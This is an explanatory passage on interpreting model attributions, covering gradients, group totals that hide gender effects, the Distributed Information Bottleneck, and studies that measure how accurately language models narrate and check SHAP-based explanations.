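A reader can sometimes use a long list by looking up only the entries they need. Ross and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 word features to tell whether a post came from a newsgroup about atheism or one about Christianity, and it was 94 percent accurate. For an example post, the gradient identified all the words that LIME did, with similar weights. It also identified words that were not in the post but would change the prediction if added. A reader can therefore look up the effect of adding "church" to a post that never mentions it, which would be impossible with a list of the post's ten most important words.

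Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, defend this kind of partial reading. A linear model may have too many features to grasp at once, but their effects add up, so a reader can study a subset of them. Similarly, someone investigating one kind of case can ignore most of a large decision tree. These partial views are faithful to the model but incomplete.

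They mainly argue that transparency is necessary for comprehension but not sufficient, because a person or a program still has to reason about the information it provides. They cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which people looking at a decision tree tended to pick the feature at the top as the most important, which it may not be. Their position paper has no experiments of its own, but the apartment studies described earlier also suggest that transparency isn't sufficient.

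The effects of a neural network's features don't simply add up, so any entry a reader looks up holds only while the other features keep their present values. Comparing two inputs can help. In the version of the lender's model where the penalty for a missed payment grows with income, two applicants differ only in income and missed payments. One has an income of 40 and one missed payment, and the other has an income of 44 and two missed payments.

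| Feature | Difference | First applicant's entry | Second applicant's entry | Average entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −10 | −11 | −10.5 |

As before, the first applicant's gradient predicts a difference of −3, when the real difference is −4. Averaging the two applicants' gradients gives exactly 4 × 1.625 − 10.5 = −4, because the gradient changes at a steady rate between them. In a deep network the average may not be exact, but a large disagreement between the two gradients is a sign that neither is reliable for the whole distance. The reader can skip debt and years in the job, because they are the same for both applicants.

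### Adding up groups

A natural shortcut for a question about many features is to add up their gradient entries. For example, a hypothetical model might score job applications by adding up weights for 5,000 words, which someone has sorted into five groups.

| Group | Words | Positive weights | Negative weights | Net | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 1,200 | +90 | −30 | +60 | 0.10 |
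| Education | 600 | +40 | −15 | +25 | 0.09 |
| Past jobs | 1,500 | +70 | −50 | +20 | 0.08 |
| Gendered words | 100 | +25 | −25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Everything else | 1,600 | +35 | −40 | −5 | 0.05 |

Each of 50 words associated with men adds half a point to the score, and each of 50 words associated with women subtracts half a point. Changing "fraternity" to "sorority" lowers the score by 1 point, as much as ten typical skill words are worth. These effects cancel in the net column, so a reader who saw only that column would conclude that gendered words have no effect.

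The total of zero correctly measures how the score would change if an application gained one copy of every word in the group, but nobody would ask about that.

Reporting the positive and negative totals separately reveals the problem, and so does reporting the average size. But neither helps if whoever chose the groups didn't think of gender. If those 100 words were part of "everything else", that group would have totals of +60 and −65 and an average size of 0.07, which would look unremarkable.

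### Revealing detail in stages

A reader who doesn't know what to ask could start with a rough explanation and add detail. Gilpin and colleagues' proposal to judge a method along the whole curve from interpretable to complete is useful here. The earlier table for the bell-curve gradient gives one such curve, with the number of entries shown against their share of the variance.

Which of two methods is more faithful can depend on how long the explanations are. Suppose one method accounts for 60 percent of a model's behaviour in ten lines and 65 percent in a thousand, while another accounts for 20 and 95 percent. A test at ten lines would favour the first method, even for an auditor who has a week and could read the thousand lines. Gilpin and colleagues also cite Herman's warning that people's ratings are biased towards simpler descriptions, so researchers who rely on them may end up with explanations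 that persuade instead of inform.

Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, build the stages into the model. In their method, the Distributed Information Bottleneck, each feature passes through its own encoder, which turns it into a noisy message. A network of any complexity then makes its prediction from all the messages. Training minimises

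loss = prediction error + β × (information in message 1 + … + information in message d)

One bit of information is enough to separate a feature's values into two equally likely groups. The method estimates the information in a message by how far its distribution is from pure noise. Training starts with β close to zero, when the network can use all the information, and raises β until the messages carry no information. A single run therefore produces models with different levels of detail, and a reader can go through them in reverse, from the roughest to the most detailed.

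Murphy and Bassett tried this on a dataset of bicycle rentals, with 12 features describing the date, time and weather.

| Total information | What the model can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | Commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and to some extent hot from cold |
| 4 bits | Also working days from other days, and the morning commute from the evening one |
| 8 to 16 bits | Also nearly every hour, finer differences in temperature, and winter from warmer seasons |

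With four bits, the model predicted rentals about as well as models that add up a separate effect for each feature, whose typical error was about 100 bicycles. Its best typical error was 38, close to the 36 of the best unrestricted model in the comparison. A short description can therefore be enough for fairly accurate predictions on some datasets. On others, the model needed information from many features at once, as when it predicted deaths in intensive care from 17 measurements or classified mice from the levels of 77 proteins.

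The stages show which distinctions matter but not what the model does with them. A reader can see that the two-bit model separates commuting times from the night, but not whether it predicts more rentals at commuting times, or how many more. Murphy and Bassett acknowledge this and warn that their results are easy to over-interpret. For example, one bit may not be a clean yes-or-no distinction, because the encoder may only partly separate some values, as it did with days of the week.

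A gradient gives the direction and size of each effect, which Murphy and Bassett's method does not show. They suggest combining their method with others that do, perhaps using only the features that it selects. But the four-bit and 16-bit models are different versions of the network and may use the same feature differently, so a reader who adds detail is switching models as well as learning more about one of them.

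### Letting software read the list

Software can check every entry against a rule. For the job-application model, a program could search all 5,000 entries for pairs such as "brother" and "sister" whose weights differ by more than 0.1, and print them. The list would be short and exact, and would reveal the effect that the group total hid. But someone has to suspect the problem before they can write the rule.

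A language model doesn't need such a specific rule, and researchers now use them to turn attributions into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five models to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education. Each prompt included the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP values, along with those values. The table gives the percentage of features for which the text correctly stated the value, direction of influence and rank.

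| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Length can't explain these errors, because the models had only three attributions to report. In 86 percent of the errors in direction, the text presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, and its explanations linked longer experience to stability and commitment. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so only 37 percent of women were given the right direction for the most important feature, compared with 70 percent of men.

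Sometimes the three features contained no reason for the decision. The education model assigned students to remedial classes if their predicted risk of failing was above just 10 percent, and in a third of cases all three features pointed towards passing. Two of the language models then invented problems, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. A reader would have no reason to doubt these explanations, because they sound like normal reasons for needing extra help.

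### Checking the summary

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, tried to correct such errors automatically. They started with 100 texts that each described four SHAP values, and 31 of these texts contained at least one error. In their best system, a language model extracted the rank, direction and value that a text gave for each feature, and a simple program compared these with the original table. The language model then revised the text. Afterwards, 3 of the 100 texts still had errors. The starting texts were the worst of four batches, which left more room for improvement.

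Adding another language model to make the text more coherent undid most of the benefit, leaving 25 or 28 faulty texts, depending on the version. Its suggestions sometimes made the explanation less faithful by grouping similar features, which changed their order, or by reversing an effect to fit common sense.

*NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system whose texts covered features with 94 percent of the total SHAP values. The texts scored 0.81 on the paper's "human-aligned" criteria, compared with 0.56 for the raw values. High coverage is useful, but a text can mention every important feature and still misstate whether it raised or lowered the model's output, so a test also has to check direction.

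The checker can be wrong too. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) gave a vision-language model heatmaps of how words in a prompt affected another model's output, and a short summary of the strongest effects. Their checks confirmed 87 percent of the claims it made about plain gradient maps and 92 percent of those about integrated gradients. A program checked the numerical claims against the data, but the same vision-language model judged the vaguer ones. Eidt and Feldhus added fixed rules to limit this circularity, though the same error could still affect both the claim and the verdict. They also tested the system on 18 students, who gave the heatmaps the lowest ratings for ease of use. Even the novices answered 95 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, so the quiz may have been too easy to show how much the text helped.

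All these checks compare the text with the attributions, not with the model the attributions describe. He and Martens state that they assume the SHAP values are faithful. The same gap exists for gradients. A text saying that neither input of the saturated network has any effect would match the gradient but mislead a reader who wants to know what happens when both inputs change a lot. A summary therefore needs one test against the attributions and another against the model, using the kind of change the reader cares about.

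In one experiment in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed part of a prompt, such as a hint that the answer was B, and recorded whether and how the model's answer changed. They then trained language models to predict these outcomes in words, rather than with a list of attributions. Readers can check such a prediction by deleting the hint and running the model again, even if they don't know what a gradient is.

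They report that a model generally explains itself better than another model can, even a more capable one. The results for describing internal features suggest that the explainer needs to be similar to the model it explains, more than it needs to be the same model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, while two closely related models scored 77 and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70. Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers translated the smaller model's activations for it. A language model graded these descriptions, and it agreed with human judges about 81 percent of the time.
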